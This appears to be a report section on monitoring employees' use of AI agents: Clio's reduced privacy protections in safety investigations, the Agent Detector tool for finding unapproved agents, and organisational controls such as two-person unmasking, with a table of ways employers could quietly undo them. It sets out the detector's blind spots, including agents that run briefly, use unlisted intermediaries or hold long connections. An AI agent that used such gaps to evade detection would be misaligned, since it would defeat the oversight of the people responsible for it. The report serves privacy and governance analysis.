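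To catch such networks, however, Anthropic runs Clio without some of its protections. Safety investigations omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final check for private information, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A person reviews suspicious clusters before Anthropic acts on them. Depending on its settings, the same software can therefore produce anonymous statistics or identify suspicious accounts. Clustering does not delete the original conversations, so employees have to trust whoever keeps them as well as whoever controls the settings.

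### Finding unapproved agents without reading prompts

All these designs assume that the company knows which agents its staff use. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to find shadow AI, meaning agents the company does not know about.

The November 2026 version detects agents without opening prompts. It reads information Windows already keeps, such as which programs are running, what they are connected to and which AI tools have left folders behind, and compares this with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 AI service addresses. A home-made agent has no product name to look up, so the detector looks for a program that is connected to a known AI service and has also started a command line.

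Both conditions are necessary, because ordinary software often downloads data and runs commands. To show this, Canale and Soulis wrote three harmless programs that behaved exactly like their test agents but contacted services unrelated to AI. Two simpler detectors that checked only behaviour flagged all three programs, while Agent Detector flagged none.

The full test ran five times on one laptop, with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. With ordinary user rights, Agent Detector found each of the 12 agents in most runs, although it found two of them in only three of the five. It flagged none of the harmless workloads. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents in most runs. The conditions were favourable because each scan took place seconds after an agent started, and the developers had already corrected the detector after earlier runs of the same test.

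The gaps are mostly a matter of timing. An agent can easily start and finish between the hourly scans.

- Canale and Soulis scanned one agent that connected only now and then 40 times at random intervals. The detector found it in 15 of those scans.
- Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites. The detector can recognise a connection to one of them only while Windows remembers the name it looked up, which was five minutes at most in the tests. An agent that keeps one connection open for an hour will usually escape.
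- The detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and one inside a Linux system running on the Windows computer.

Commercial products are easier to find because they leave installation records and settings folders. When the developers tested the detector on one of their own computers, its results matched a separate inventory for all nine tools they checked. So an employer would probably learn that Dana had installed a well-known coding agent, but could easily miss a short script she had written herself.

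With this design, the employer learns which agent Dana uses, but not what she asked it or what it did. If an unapproved agent sent salaries to an outside address, the detector could show that the agent was on her computer, but the company would have to reconstruct the rest from other logs.

Even these sparse findings are personal. Canale and Soulis point out that an hourly record of active tools shows, over time, when someone works with an agent. They therefore treat how long the records are kept and who may search them as part of the design.

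Employees also have to trust the people who install the detector. It runs with the computer's highest privileges and briefly reads program settings that may include passwords, although it does not store them. The source code is public, so a works council's expert could check these claims. But the detector also has a silent mode, meant for a trial phase before the company starts showing users an on-screen notice. An administrator can switch to this mode by changing the installation command, and the scans would then continue without any notice to Dana.

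### Controls on the people who read

With each of these designs, someone could still see more than the rules allow. Employers can limit that person with organisational controls, which mostly require staff time.

The invented works agreement for Dana's company already replaces names with codes and requires analysts to justify looking up the name behind a code. Separate custody would add a further safeguard, because someone outside the security team would keep the list that links codes to accounts. Each session should get a new code, so that identifying Dana once does not reveal her other sessions.

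Under two-person unmasking, two people other than the analyst must agree before a name is revealed. The company can enforce this by encrypting the list so that opening it takes two keys, held, for example, by the data protection officer and a member of the works council. If analysts needed a name in one of every ten flagged sessions, the two would rule on roughly four requests a day under the assumptions above. That is manageable, but each would need a deputy in case an intruder uses someone's login at night.

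The remaining controls concern the records. The system logs who opens which session and deletes the text of ordinary sessions after a short time, and nobody may use the records to judge employees' performance. The table shows how an employer could undo each control without announcing it.

| Control | How an employer could quietly undo it |
|---|---|
| Separate custody of names | Give analysts a second log, such as the database's, that shows Dana's login at the same minute |
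| Two-person unmasking | Replace the holders of the keys with people who report to the same manager and approve everything |
| Logged access | Keep the log but stop anyone from checking it, or exempt administrators' searches |
| Short retention of content | Lengthen the period on a settings page, or leave a copy in a compliance archive |
| No use for performance | Let a manager ask an analyst how someone is doing |

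The ban on using monitoring data to judge performance is the easiest safeguard to get around, because a manager can ask an analyst about an employee without changing a setting or leaving a record. Storing employees' names separately from the traces can fail even if no one acts in bad faith. If Dana's agent works under her login, the database log contains her name, and an analyst who has both the log and the traces can tell which traces are hers by comparing the times. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the log and the traces with different teams or remove exact times from the traces.

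Deletion is the most durable of these controls, because an employer that later lengthens its retention period still cannot recover text it has already deleted everywhere. A promise not to collect certain fields protects employees in a similar way, since changing the policy later exposes only later sessions.

An employer can also make changes to its monitoring rules harder to hide. In Oswal's system, each log entry includes a hash of the tiers that applied to the action, so anyone who compares entries can see when the company began to disclose more. An employer could do the same for retention periods, minimum group sizes and the monitor's instructions, and automatically notify the works council whenever one of them changes. The council would then learn, for example, that a minimum group size had dropped from ten to five without having to read any traces. In a company without a works council,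 the notice could go to employees.
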